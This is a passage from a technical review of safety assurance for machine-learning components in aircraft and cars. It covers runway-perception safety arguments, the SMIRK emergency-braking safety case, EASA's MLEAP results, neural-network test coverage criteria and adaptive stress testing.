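The creators trained one model for each light condition and one on all the images. Paul and colleagues compare the models by test loss, which combines the mean squared errors of the two outputs, so lower is better. These are the results for three of the five models:

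| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |

The safety argument uses the model trained on all conditions. This model does better at night than the one trained only on night images, and Paul and colleagues present this as a sign that it generalises across light conditions, though they note that it performs much worse at night than by day. Its loss at night is four to six times its loss by day. A shortage of night images doesn't explain this gap, because they make up a quarter of the training set.

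It is hard to tell how dangerous a loss of 15.7 would be, because the figure combines errors in position and heading. If all of it came from the position estimate, and that estimate was in metres, the typical error would be about four metres. If much of it came from the heading, the aircraft might be near the centre line but pointing the wrong way.

### Where the night result goes in the argument

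Under intent, the developers need a requirement against which the night result could pass or fail. The system requirement is for the perception unit to work out the aircraft's angle to the centre line during approach and landing. It sets no limit on the error and does not mention the distance from the centre line. It also covers the approach, whereas the training images show an aircraft already on the runway. The requirement for the network itself is nearly identical, and a network that computed the angle very badly would satisfy the literal wording of both.

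The correctness argument has the same problem, because it consists of checking the network against its requirements. A further requirement is that the training data must include all known variations that could affect the output, apart from deliberate attacks. The data already includes night images, so the developers could meet this requirement in full and still have a network that performs poorly after dark.

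That leaves innocuity. A bad estimate at night could contribute to misleading steering, which the hazard assessment classes as catastrophic. Paul and colleagues accept that a perception unit cannot detect that its own estimate is wrong on an ordinary image, so they put the safeguard in the flight management system, which must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They do not define how far apart the estimates must be to count as disagreeing. Darkness also affects all three cameras at once, and if two networks make the same error, the system does not announce a failure.

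Even a successful announcement may not be enough, because it replaces incorrect steering with no steering, which the same hazard assessment also classes as catastrophic. A supervising pilot could take over, but Paul and colleagues also consider a version with no human supervisor, where the announcement has no obvious recipient.

They offer these requirements as illustrations, and it would be unfair to judge them as a finished application. The more general difficulty is that the argument has a place for every kind of evidence and contains almost none. It does not prescribe how to show that a premise holds. Several of the problems that Paul and colleagues leave open are ones that the premises depend on:

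- how to define an abnormal image, which the input filter needs in order to keep the network within its scope;
- how to test efficiently whether data represent a complex set of operating conditions, which bears on both intent and correctness;
- how to estimate a network's probability of failure and detect its failures in operation, which bears on innocuity.

The exercise improved the guidance. An earlier version of the argument had worked for a level D system, where the consequences of failure were minor, but the harder runway case exposed gaps in it. The developers had shrunk and altered every image before training, so the new version assumes that an upstream component will treat images identically in training, testing and flight. It also counts ordinary wrong answers as possible failures and allows requirements on later components to deal with them.

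### A complete safety case for a simulated car

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues presented a complete safety argument for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a commercial driving simulator. Over a two-year project, the team followed AMLAS, the University of York's method for building an assurance case, and produced all 34 items it calls for. They believe theirs is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. They published the software, the data and the argument so others can check their conclusions.

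In SMIRK, when the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network examines the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data and whether the detection is physically plausible (for example, that the pedestrian is not in mid-air). If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

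The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, the team found that the safety case became large.

Unlike the runway requirements, SMIRK's are numerical. For instance, the network must detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues took that figure from a worked example in AMLAS rather than deriving it from a tolerable rate of collisions. They then used a feasibility analysis and system tests to check that it was suitable for SMIRK. Because AMLAS sets no pass marks, developers could come to treat its illustrative figures as pass marks.

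The simulator offered eight human figures. The team used three for development, two for internal tests and three for the final verification, so no figure appeared in more than one set. This avoids the problem of near-identical images in the training and test data, but it also means that the network learned what people look like from two men and a woman. The verification figures were a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. The final tests used 208,884 images:

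| Measure | Limit in the tests | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. Adding the safety cage fixed this but increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. With the cage, all four results were within their limits, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met every requirement.

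One argument for this trade is that, in the team's judgement, a driver can usually brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but cannot counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. Another is that the camera takes ten images a second, so a miss in one image need not lead to a collision.

However, the published tables show that the cage caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and that 2,546 of them involved the road worker. Each figure walked the same routes, so about a third of the close-range images should show him. On that assumption, the complete system missed him in roughly 8% of those images, which is above the 7% limit that the system meets on average. One plausible explanation is that the cage is built to reject unfamiliar images, and nobody in the development data wore work clothes. Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most troublesome group and found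 that the system met its limits for them, but they did not examine the road worker separately.

The limit for sequences also differs between two parts of the safety case. The requirement allows the network to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test results use a limit of 3%. The complete system's rate of 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The guidance also had good effects. The team formally inspected the requirements and data specifications, and the requirements inspection found two missing requirements. One was that the network must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the road worker's results cast doubt on whether it does. The process therefore led the team to write down the right requirement and collect the data to test it, but it did not ensure that anyone would notice what the data showed.

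Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. One of their main lessons is that simulated data particularly limit the value of negative examples, which are objects the system should ignore. The negative examples in the final verification were cubes and pyramids, so the low rate of false detections is little evidence of how SMIRK would respond to dogs, signposts or blown rubbish. They also found that the formula for choosing between candidate models determines important trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.

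### Trying out the learning assurance objectives

MLEAP, the research project that informed EASA's advice on data completeness, looked for practical ways to meet the hardest learning assurance objectives. An Airbus subsidiary, France's national testing laboratory and the verification software vendor Numalis spent two years on it. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports their results for three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and replacing the ACAS Xu tables. Airbus projects had already built models for the first two, so the team could compare existing practice with what the guidance would require.

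For speech, the measure was the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the sentence. The target was at most 10%, a level that earlier research associated with wide user acceptance, and did not come from a safety assessment. Airbus's model had an error rate of 11.43% on Airbus test recordings, close to the target, but 91.05% on ATCO2, an open collection with more accents and other airports.

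Much of this is because Airbus had recorded its data only at French airports, so the model had learned French-accented English and the names of French airports. Two larger models that the team adapted to the Airbus recordings had error rates of about 15% on Airbus data and 29% to 30% on ATCO2. Their performance dropped much less between the two datasets, but they still missed the target on both.

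This example supports both sides of the dispute over evidence. A reviewer who asked where the recordings came from, as the data objectives require, would have had reason to doubt the score of 11.43% before anyone tested the model elsewhere. But only running the model could have shown whether its error rate at other airports would be 20% or 90%.

The damage detectors had a target of 95%, and the stated aim was to find all or most of the damage. The first models reached an average precision of 62% for dents and 41% for lightning strikes. The lightning test contained only eleven strikes, of which the model found seven. The team then tried a newer type of network and reported that its 98% accuracy met the target for lightning. That figure is the model's precision, the share of its detections that were real strikes. Its recall, the share of real strikes that it detected, was 38.5% (five of the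 13 strikes in six test images).

EASA reports both numbers, and the team acknowledges that the model struggles to find every strike. But the objective was to detect damage, and a detector that misses most of it has not usefully met that objective. EASA's guidance lets the applicant propose the measure as well as the pass mark, and this case shows how much can depend on the choice of measure.

The most systematic result concerns LM-04, the objective that asks for a limit on the generalisation gap. The team calculated limits in several ways for all three tasks. These are the ranges from four methods, applied after training:

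| Network | Approximate number of trainable parameters | Limits on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Dent detector | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Speech recogniser | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |

For ACAS Xu, which has a small network and a huge amount of data, the limits are tight enough to be informative. But they apply to the average error in the scores, and the scores of two advisories may differ by as little as 1%, so a small error can still make the system choose the wrong one. For the two larger networks, the team calls the limits vacuous, meaning true but too loose to guarantee anything useful. It estimates that tight limits for networks of this kind would need more than a billion training examples.

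A vacuous limit can still satisfy the wording of the guidance. LM-14 requires the applicant to verify the promised limit on test data, and the limits for the speech models passed that check, even though Airbus's model failed badly on recordings from elsewhere. The team concludes that limits must be tight enough to be informative. LM-04 requires only that they be "quantifiable", so a reviewer would have to insist on tight ones.

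Data completeness and representativeness were no easier to measure. The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence them and tested a range of tools, but none could isolate even some of those factors. The project's executive summary, EASA's *MLEAP*, describes the information from all the methods as "fuzzy" and in need of rigorous expert analysis. The methods gave no helpful results when applied to numerical representations of speech, which matters because unrepresentative speech data caused the project's worst failure.

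### Whether following guidance makes systems safer

None of these studies has a comparison group. One team built SMIRK once, using AMLAS, and nobody knows what the same people would have built without it. They might have skipped the inspection and never written the requirement about appearance, or they might have spent the time on more tests and noticed the road worker. The researchers also judged their own arguments. SMIRK's reviewers came from the organisations that built it, and the outside check on the finished safety case was the journal's peer review, whose reviewers had less time and less reason to object than a regulator's specialists would have had.

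Case studies are useful for showing whether people can follow the guidance, how much work it takes and where it is unclear. A single serious problem in a case that met all the requirements would also refute a claim that the guidance is sufficient. However, case studies can't show that systems built under the guidance fail less often.

John McDermid of the University of York, which later produced AMLAS, raised the same doubt about standards for conventional software in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001). Standards in different countries and industries prescribe different techniques for software of similar importance, and McDermid found little evidence connecting the techniques to the failure rates they are supposed to deliver. He proposed that developers work out how their software could contribute to each hazard and collect direct evidence about those failures. AMLAS and the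 overarching properties both draw partly on this approach.

Patrick Graydon and Holloway, who wrote the definitions of the overarching properties, took up the problem in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015). They argue that society already relies on these standards without knowing whether they work, so it is running an experiment without collecting the data. They drew on a workshop about how to run such an experiment properly. One difficulty is deciding what "work" means. It could mean that software meeting a standard is safe enough, or only that it is safer than it would have been otherwise. Researchers must also decide whether to assess a standard as written or as companies apply it. Historical data are hard to obtain, and suitable engineers are hard to recruit for a controlled trial.

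Defenders of the standards can point to the accident record that Rushby cited. It is evidence that the process does not often let lethal coding errors through, because if it did, there would have been crashes by now. The 737 MAX crashes do not undermine this evidence, since they came from wrong requirements.

The record is much weaker evidence that the standard itself is responsible. Airliners have backup systems and trained crews who deal with many failures before they become accidents. The companies that make flight software are experienced, reuse designs that have flown for years, and test their aircraft extensively. The industry also investigates incidents and corrects what it finds. All of this happens alongside DO-178C, and nearly all airliner software follows the standard, so there is no similar fleet without it to compare. The record therefore supports the whole system of aviation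 safety, but we cannot tell from it which of the 71 objectives at level A contribute to safety.

The record also transfers poorly to neural networks, because learning assurance replaces many parts of the old process and no one has flown systems built with the replacements long enough to learn anything from accidents. The June 2026 report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* nevertheless recommends new standards specific to AI. This is probably sensible, since regulators need something to apply, but it would be good to plan how to evaluate those standards before they become mandatory.

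Neural networks might make part of that evaluation cheaper. Researchers could give several teams the same simulator and the same task, assign half of them at random to follow AMLAS, and test all the finished networks on pedestrians and conditions that no team had seen. SMIRK's public software and data would be a reasonable starting point. Such a trial could show whether the guidance reduces common errors, like the one with the road worker, but not whether it prevents failures that occur once in ten million hours, because no affordable number of teams and tests would produce enough such failures to compare.

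## Test coverage: measuring how much of a network has been exercised

EASA's objectives and AMLAS both call for tests but don't specify how many are enough. For conventional software, engineers judge this partly by coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests have run. Since 2017, researchers have tried to define an equivalent for neural networks and to find out whether tests with higher coverage reveal more faults.

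### Coverage in ordinary software

Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage also requires the tests to take both paths at every decision. For level A software, DO-178C adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Four tests are enough:

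| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 alone make every condition true once and false once, but they change all three conditions together. If a programmer had forgotten the condition on b, both tests would still pass, but test 4 would fail. In the full set, tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third.

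None of these measures works on the code that runs a neural network, which is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and moves on to the next unit. In a ReLU network, the only decision is whether a unit's sum is above zero, and it has a single condition. Almost any input runs every line and takes both branches, because it leaves some units above zero and others below. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can achieve 100% structural coverage. The learned behaviour is in the weights, and the same lines of code would run with any other weights.

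### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting units instead of lines of code. "Neuron" is another word for a unit, so they called the measure neuron coverage. A unit counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test:

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of units and $T$ is the set of test inputs. A small layer that Sun and colleagues use as an example has two inputs and three units:

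$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 4x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, -2x_2), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\, -x_1 + x_2)$$

The input (0, 1) gives outputs of 1, 0 and 1. With a threshold of zero, it covers two of the three units, or 67%. The input (0, −1) gives 0, 2 and 0, which covers the remaining unit, so the two tests together achieve 100% coverage. But neither test makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ positive together, as the input (1, −1) does. If the network fails only when both are active, these tests will miss the failure.

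The score also depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the same two tests cover only $h_2$, for a score of 33%. The network's task does not determine which threshold is right.

Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with code coverage on 15 networks. Ten random inputs ran all of the code for every network. With unit outputs scaled to between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the same inputs covered 26% to 33% of the units in three small networks for reading digits, and at most 1.5% in three large networks for classifying photographs. Pei and colleagues took this as evidence that neuron coverage is the better measure of how thorough the tests are. The result shows that neuron coverage can distinguish between sets of tests where code coverage cannot, but not that the distinction is related to faults. Sun and colleagues consider the criterion too weak, because a few training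 inputs can be enough to reach 100%.

### Finer criteria

One way to make the criterion harder to satisfy is to look at how active each unit was. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, record the lowest and highest output of each unit on the training data and divide that range into $k$ equal sections. Their $k$-multisection coverage is the share of all these sections that the tests reach:

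$$\text{KMN}(T, k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} (\text{number of sections of } n \text{ that } T \text{ reaches})}{k \times |N|}$$

Suppose $h_1$ ranged from 0 to 10 in training and $k$ is 5. Outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of its five sections. An output of 12 reaches none of them but counts towards neuron boundary coverage, a separate criterion for outputs outside the training range. Each input gives only one output per unit, so full multisection coverage takes at least $k$ inputs.

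Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks by treating a unit in one layer as a condition and a unit in the next layer as a decision. Under their sign-sign criterion, two test inputs cover a pair if moving from one input to the other changes the on/off state of both units but of no other unit in the first unit's layer. Three related criteria replace one or both of these on/off changes with a change in value that the developers consider significant. An ACAS Xu network with six layers of fifty units has 12,500 such pairs between its hidden layers, so full coverage is much harder to reach than with neuron coverage.

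The analogy with MC/DC is imperfect, as one of their own examples shows. A unit in the next layer computes $2h_1 - 7h_2 + h_3$, which is 0.8 for the input (0.1, 0) and −14 for (0, −1). Between the two inputs, $h_1$ and the next-layer unit both switch off while the other units in $h_1$'s layer keep their states (a sum of exactly zero counts as on), so this pair of units is covered. But the sum fell to −14 because $h_2$ rose from 0 to 2. If only $h_1$ had changed, the sum would have been zero and the next-layer unit would have stayed on. Holding a condition constant in ordinary code removes its influence because the condition is only true or false, whereas a unit that stays on can still change in value and affect the result.

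Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object that criteria based on counting units reveal little about any single input. For example, neuron boundary coverage ignores how far outside the training range an output lies. Kim et al. instead record the outputs of all the chosen units, which they call an activation trace, and measure how much an input's trace differs from those of the training data.

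They give two definitions of this surprise. One estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new trace and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so rarer responses score higher. The other is a ratio of distances:

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest training example of the same class, } x_a}{\text{distance from } x_a \text{ to the nearest training example of another class}}$$

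Suppose a network classifies an image as a pedestrian. If the trace is 3 units from the nearest pedestrian in the training data, and that example is 4 units from the nearest non-pedestrian, the surprise is 3/4, or 0.75. This ratio needs classes, so it doesn't suit a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line. The density version doesn't need classes.

To turn surprise into a coverage figure, Kim and colleagues set an upper limit on surprise, divide the range below it into equal buckets, and report the share of buckets that contain at least one test. The limit is necessary because a surprising input can be irrelevant. For a network that classifies animals, a photograph of a traffic sign could have a very high surprise score but would be useless as a test. Someone must therefore judge how surprising a relevant input can be, and that judgement affects the coverage figure.

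### Generating inputs to raise coverage

A coverage measure can also guide a search for new tests. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 studies and describe the usual loop:

1. Choose some existing inputs as seeds and decide which to use first.
2. Change a seed, for instance by making an image darker.
3. Run the network on the new input and record its output and the coverage.
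4. Check whether the output is wrong.
5. Keep the new input as a seed if it increased coverage.
6. Repeat until coverage reaches a target or the time runs out.

Step 4 is difficult because nobody has labelled the new image. One solution is metamorphic testing, in which testers specify how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, without needing to know the right answer for either. DeepTest, a tool for testing self-driving cars, alters a road image to simulate different weather and checks that the car would still behave the same way. Testers can also specify that the output should change in a predictable way. If they mirror the image from a camera on an aircraft's nose, the estimated distance from the centre line should keep its size but change sides.

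Metamorphic tests take little effort and can expose real faults, but passing them is weak evidence that a network works correctly. For example, a network that always reported a distance of zero would pass both the weather test and the mirror test.

Pei and colleagues compare several networks that do the same job. Their program starts from an image that all the networks put in the same class $c$, selects one network $j$ to disagree with the others, and adjusts the image in small steps to increase this sum:

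$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the confidence of network $k$ that the image belongs to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a unit that no test has covered yet. The first two terms push the networks' predictions apart, and the last raises coverage. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance these aims.

Running on a laptop, the program took about a second on average to find a disagreement between the networks. In one case, a network steered a simulated car correctly around a bend but turned it into the guard rail when the program made the image slightly darker. The method cannot find errors that all the networks share. Such errors may be common if the networks' developers used similar data.

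The benefit of coverage is less clear. Pei and colleagues ran the search on digit images three times with the coverage term and three times without it. Adding the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, 789 to 680, and 734 to 658. They considered this worthwhile because the generated images were more diverse, and many disagreements can have the same cause. However, they measured diversity by how much the images had changed from their seeds, which does not establish that the failures had different causes.

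### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Early support for the finer criteria came from adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes calculated to make the network fail. Ma and colleagues used four methods to generate them for five networks and found that adding the examples to a test set increased its coverage. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects.

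This comparison changes two things at once, because the new inputs increase coverage and were also designed to cause failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper with preliminary results, argued that the search for adversarial inputs probably explained the faults that earlier studies had credited to coverage. Li, Ma and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural examples were sparse.

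Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this on a larger scale. They added a term to two standard methods for generating adversarial examples. The term rewards inputs that spread activity more evenly over a layer, which raises neuron coverage. They varied the term's strength, the layers it applied to and the size of the permitted change to each image, and measured coverage at four thresholds.

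The eight networks ranged from 478 to 563,210 units. Four read digits, two classified small colour photographs and two steered a car. The team generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images, and examined 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three desirable properties:

| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the network to fail | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
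| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces an even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The negative results on failures are partly to be expected. The attack methods are already designed to cause failures, so adding a second goal will often make them worse at the first. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using neuron coverage to guide an attack, but weaker evidence about whether ordinary test sets of real images reveal more ordinary mistakes when their coverage is higher. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

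Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided generation with methods that follow the network's gradients, the directions in which small changes to an input most affect the output. They also compared how well the two approaches supply examples for retraining. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) took up the same question in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They write that the earlier finding casts doubt on existing criteria because the coverage-driven method was less effective. This fits the results from *DeepXplore*, where the search found more disagreements without the coverage term.

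### Failures on inputs that cannot occur

In 44 of the 64 comparisons, images looked less natural as coverage rose. This is at least as worrying as the fault detection results, because a failure matters for certification only if the input could occur in the operational design domain.

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two automatic scores that assess a whole set of images, one by comparing the set with real photographs. The scores can show that a set has become less realistic, but not which images are invalid. Because the scores are tuned to natural photographs, the researchers left the digit networks out of this part of the study. A certification team would need to know whether each failure was possible, and for now a person usually has to judge that by looking at it.

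Altering an image can also change its correct label. If a program alters a handwritten 4 until most people would read it as a 9, a network that answers 9 is correct, but an automatic check against the original label records a fault.

Invalid inputs distort coverage figures as well. An image of static might activate units that no photograph of a runway would, raising the coverage figure without testing any more of the domain. Pei and colleagues reduce this problem by restricting how their program can change an image. It can make the image uniformly lighter or darker, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. These restrictions make it easier to argue that a failure is realistic, but they limit the search to changes that somebody thought to allow.

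### Newer criteria and larger networks

Researchers have proposed many more criteria since the experiments above, which are several years old. In their survey, Guo and colleagues list dozens, including some that follow chains of important units through the network and others that track how units influence one another. The number of publications dipped slightly in 2021, which they connect with growing scepticism about existing criteria, and then recovered. Nearly all the criteria for ordinary layered networks still require the tester to choose settings.

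There is less research on other architectures. The survey lists one criterion for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. This criterion measures activity in the attention layers, which relate each word to the others, and ignores words and pairs of words that matter little to the result. Two other studies propose criteria for reinforcement learning, including some that count combinations of states and actions instead of units. Guo and colleagues observe that coverage research rarely deals with generative models.

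*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) keeps the original assumption that the activity of units can show whether inputs have covered all possible cases. But full neuron coverage left some combinations untested even in the three-unit layer above, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), the most useful recent study, critiques NeuraL Coverage (NLC), a measure that other researchers introduced in 2023 to avoid arbitrary thresholds. NLC is based on how widely the outputs of the units in a layer vary and how they vary together. Adding tests can lower the score, even though the larger set tests everything that the smaller one did. For example, if two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but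 adding two tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

To deal with this, NLC ignores any test that would lower the figure, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the same example, running the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 first gives a final figure of 62.5, while running them last gives 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks. The highest and lowest figures differed by up to 4.2% on small images and up to 10.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the figure revealed very little about the rest of the network.

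In the same study, Kim and colleagues question how researchers evaluate coverage. The original evaluation of NLC relied on the assumption that ordinary test images are better at revealing faults than slightly perturbed images that leave the network's answers unchanged. They tested this assumption on 101 mutants, which are networks with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary images detected 44 mutants and the perturbed images 46. This difference is too small to show that the perturbed images are better, but the result does not support the assumption that they are worse.

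Mutants are a sensible next step because they represent mistakes developers make, such as poor training settings. Most earlier studies counted only adversarial examples as faults, and a comprehensive collection of real faults does not yet exist. Until it does, both the good and the poor results for coverage mostly concern adversarial examples, which are an unusual kind of failure.

### Covering the operating conditions instead

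Defenders of coverage can drop the analogy with code and measure how much of the input space the tests have reached. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that measures based on a network's structure can be burdensome because developers retrain models often. They think testing gives more assurance when it combines these measures with others that do not depend on the implementation.

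For a landing camera, the simplest version of input coverage uses the parameters that define the operational design domain. EASA already expects applicants to evaluate performance over all pairs of those parameters. Gaps in this coverage are easy to interpret. If no test combines a low sun with a wet runway, engineers know which images to collect, which they can't learn from the fact that a particular unit was inactive. The number of parameter pairs also stays the same when developers replace a small network with a large one.

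A list of parameters describes images only roughly, so some researchers use a second network to find the dimensions. Guo and colleagues describe input distribution coverage, in which a network learns to compress each training image into a short list of numbers. Testers divide the range of each number into intervals, filter out test inputs unlike the training data, and count how many combinations of intervals the remaining tests reach. Kim and colleagues report in their 2026 review that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection, a better result than neuron coverage has shown.

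Its weakness is that the dimensions come from the training data. If the developers collected no images of standing water, the compressed representation may not capture it, and the filter may discard images that would reveal the problem. The tests could then cover every combination and still miss a condition that the aircraft will encounter. The explicit list has a similar weakness, but a reviewer can read it and notice what is missing.

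Another alternative is test diversity, in which testers choose inputs that differ from one another as much as possible instead of aiming for a fixed set of targets. This is useful when labelling is expensive, because testers label fewer near-duplicates. But the result depends on how they measure difference. Two images can look identical to a person and produce very different activity in the network, or the reverse. When Kim and colleagues applied one published clustering method to a standard set of 10,000 test images, it found 40 clusters, so by that measure 40 well-chosen images represented the diversity of the whole set. This implies that the other 9,960 images added nothing, which is hard to accept if the aim is to find rare failures.

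### When to stop testing

Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage score should never fall when testers add tests, should not depend on the order of the tests and should have a known maximum. Developers cannot use a score that lacks these properties to decide when they have tested enough. NLC lacks them, but several older criteria have them, which raises the question of what a perfect score on each of those would establish.

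| Criterion | What the tester chooses | What 100% establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Threshold | Every unit was active at least once |
| $k$-multisection coverage | Number of sections | Every unit's output reached all parts of its training range |
| Surprise coverage | Upper limit, buckets and units | The tests ranged from familiar to unfamiliar inputs |
| Pairs of domain parameters | Parameters and intervals | Every listed pair of conditions occurred in some test |

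Only the measure in the last row covers conditions in which the aircraft will operate. The others cover events inside the network, and no study has linked a given score on any of them to a given failure rate.

Research on conventional software has also found that code coverage may not correlate with fault detection, as Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge. But in aviation, MC/DC does more than require thorough testing, as Rushby observed. Engineers write their tests from the requirements without trying to raise the score, so the score is an independent check on whether the requirements and tests account for all of the code. Individual units in a neural network have no corresponding requirements, so a gap in neuron coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement. Coverage-guided generation creates inputs to raise the score, so the score is no longer an independent check, and a score of 100%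 mainly shows that the search for those inputs succeeded.

Structural coverage can still help guide a search for failures, alongside other guides, provided that somebody checks whether the failures are realistic. The search may need to cover sequences of images as well as single ones, because an error in one frame may be harmless while a run of errors takes the aircraft off the runway. Testing sequences requires a simulation in which the network's outputs affect what the camera records next.

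Coverage of the operational design domain can reasonably serve as a minimum requirement. A regulator could refuse to consider an application until every listed pair of conditions has been tested, and could require separate results for each pair. The separate results matter because coverage records only that a test took place. The final tests of the SMIRK braking system included the road worker, so a coverage count would have shown no gap. The problem was visible only in the road worker results.

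Even complete domain coverage does not show that a network has been tested enough. If the network correctly processes one image of a wet runway in low sun, the criterion is satisfied for that combination of conditions, but this is almost no evidence that it will process the next thousand correctly. The number of images needed for each combination has to be worked out statistically, from the failure rate that the regulator will tolerate and how often those conditions occur in service.

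## Searching simulations for failures

A wrong output does not always cause an accident. An autopilot can recover from one bad position estimate, but perhaps not from several in a row. Tests on stored images cannot distinguish these cases because the network's output does not affect the next image.

To find out which errors matter, engineers have to simulate the whole control loop: the sensors, the network, the autopilot or pilot, the motion of the vehicle, and the traffic around it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, cites work in which the inputs found to cause failures differed between fixed-input and closed-loop tests.

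Each extra second of closed-loop simulation multiplies the number of ways events can unfold, and in a mature system almost none of them lead to a failure. Random simulation can therefore run for a very long time without finding one, so researchers have built programs that search for failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (AST), look for the most likely way in which a system could fail. A reinforcement learning program, the searcher, takes over everything in the simulation that chance would normally decide:

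1. The simulator starts in a state $s_0$, which includes the positions and speeds of all the vehicles and whatever the system under test holds in memory.
2. The searcher picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust, a sensor error or another pilot's turn. A disturbance model gives its probability density, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance, runs the system under test and moves everything forward one step.
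4. This repeats until a failure occurs or time runs out.
5. The searcher receives a reward and starts again, gradually favouring disturbances that have earned more.

The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a non-negative constant, and $d$ is the miss distance, which shows the searcher whether it is getting closer to a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the one with the most likely disturbances scores highest. Without the log-probability term, the results would be mostly useless, because the searcher could always make an oncoming car swerve into the automated driver's lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

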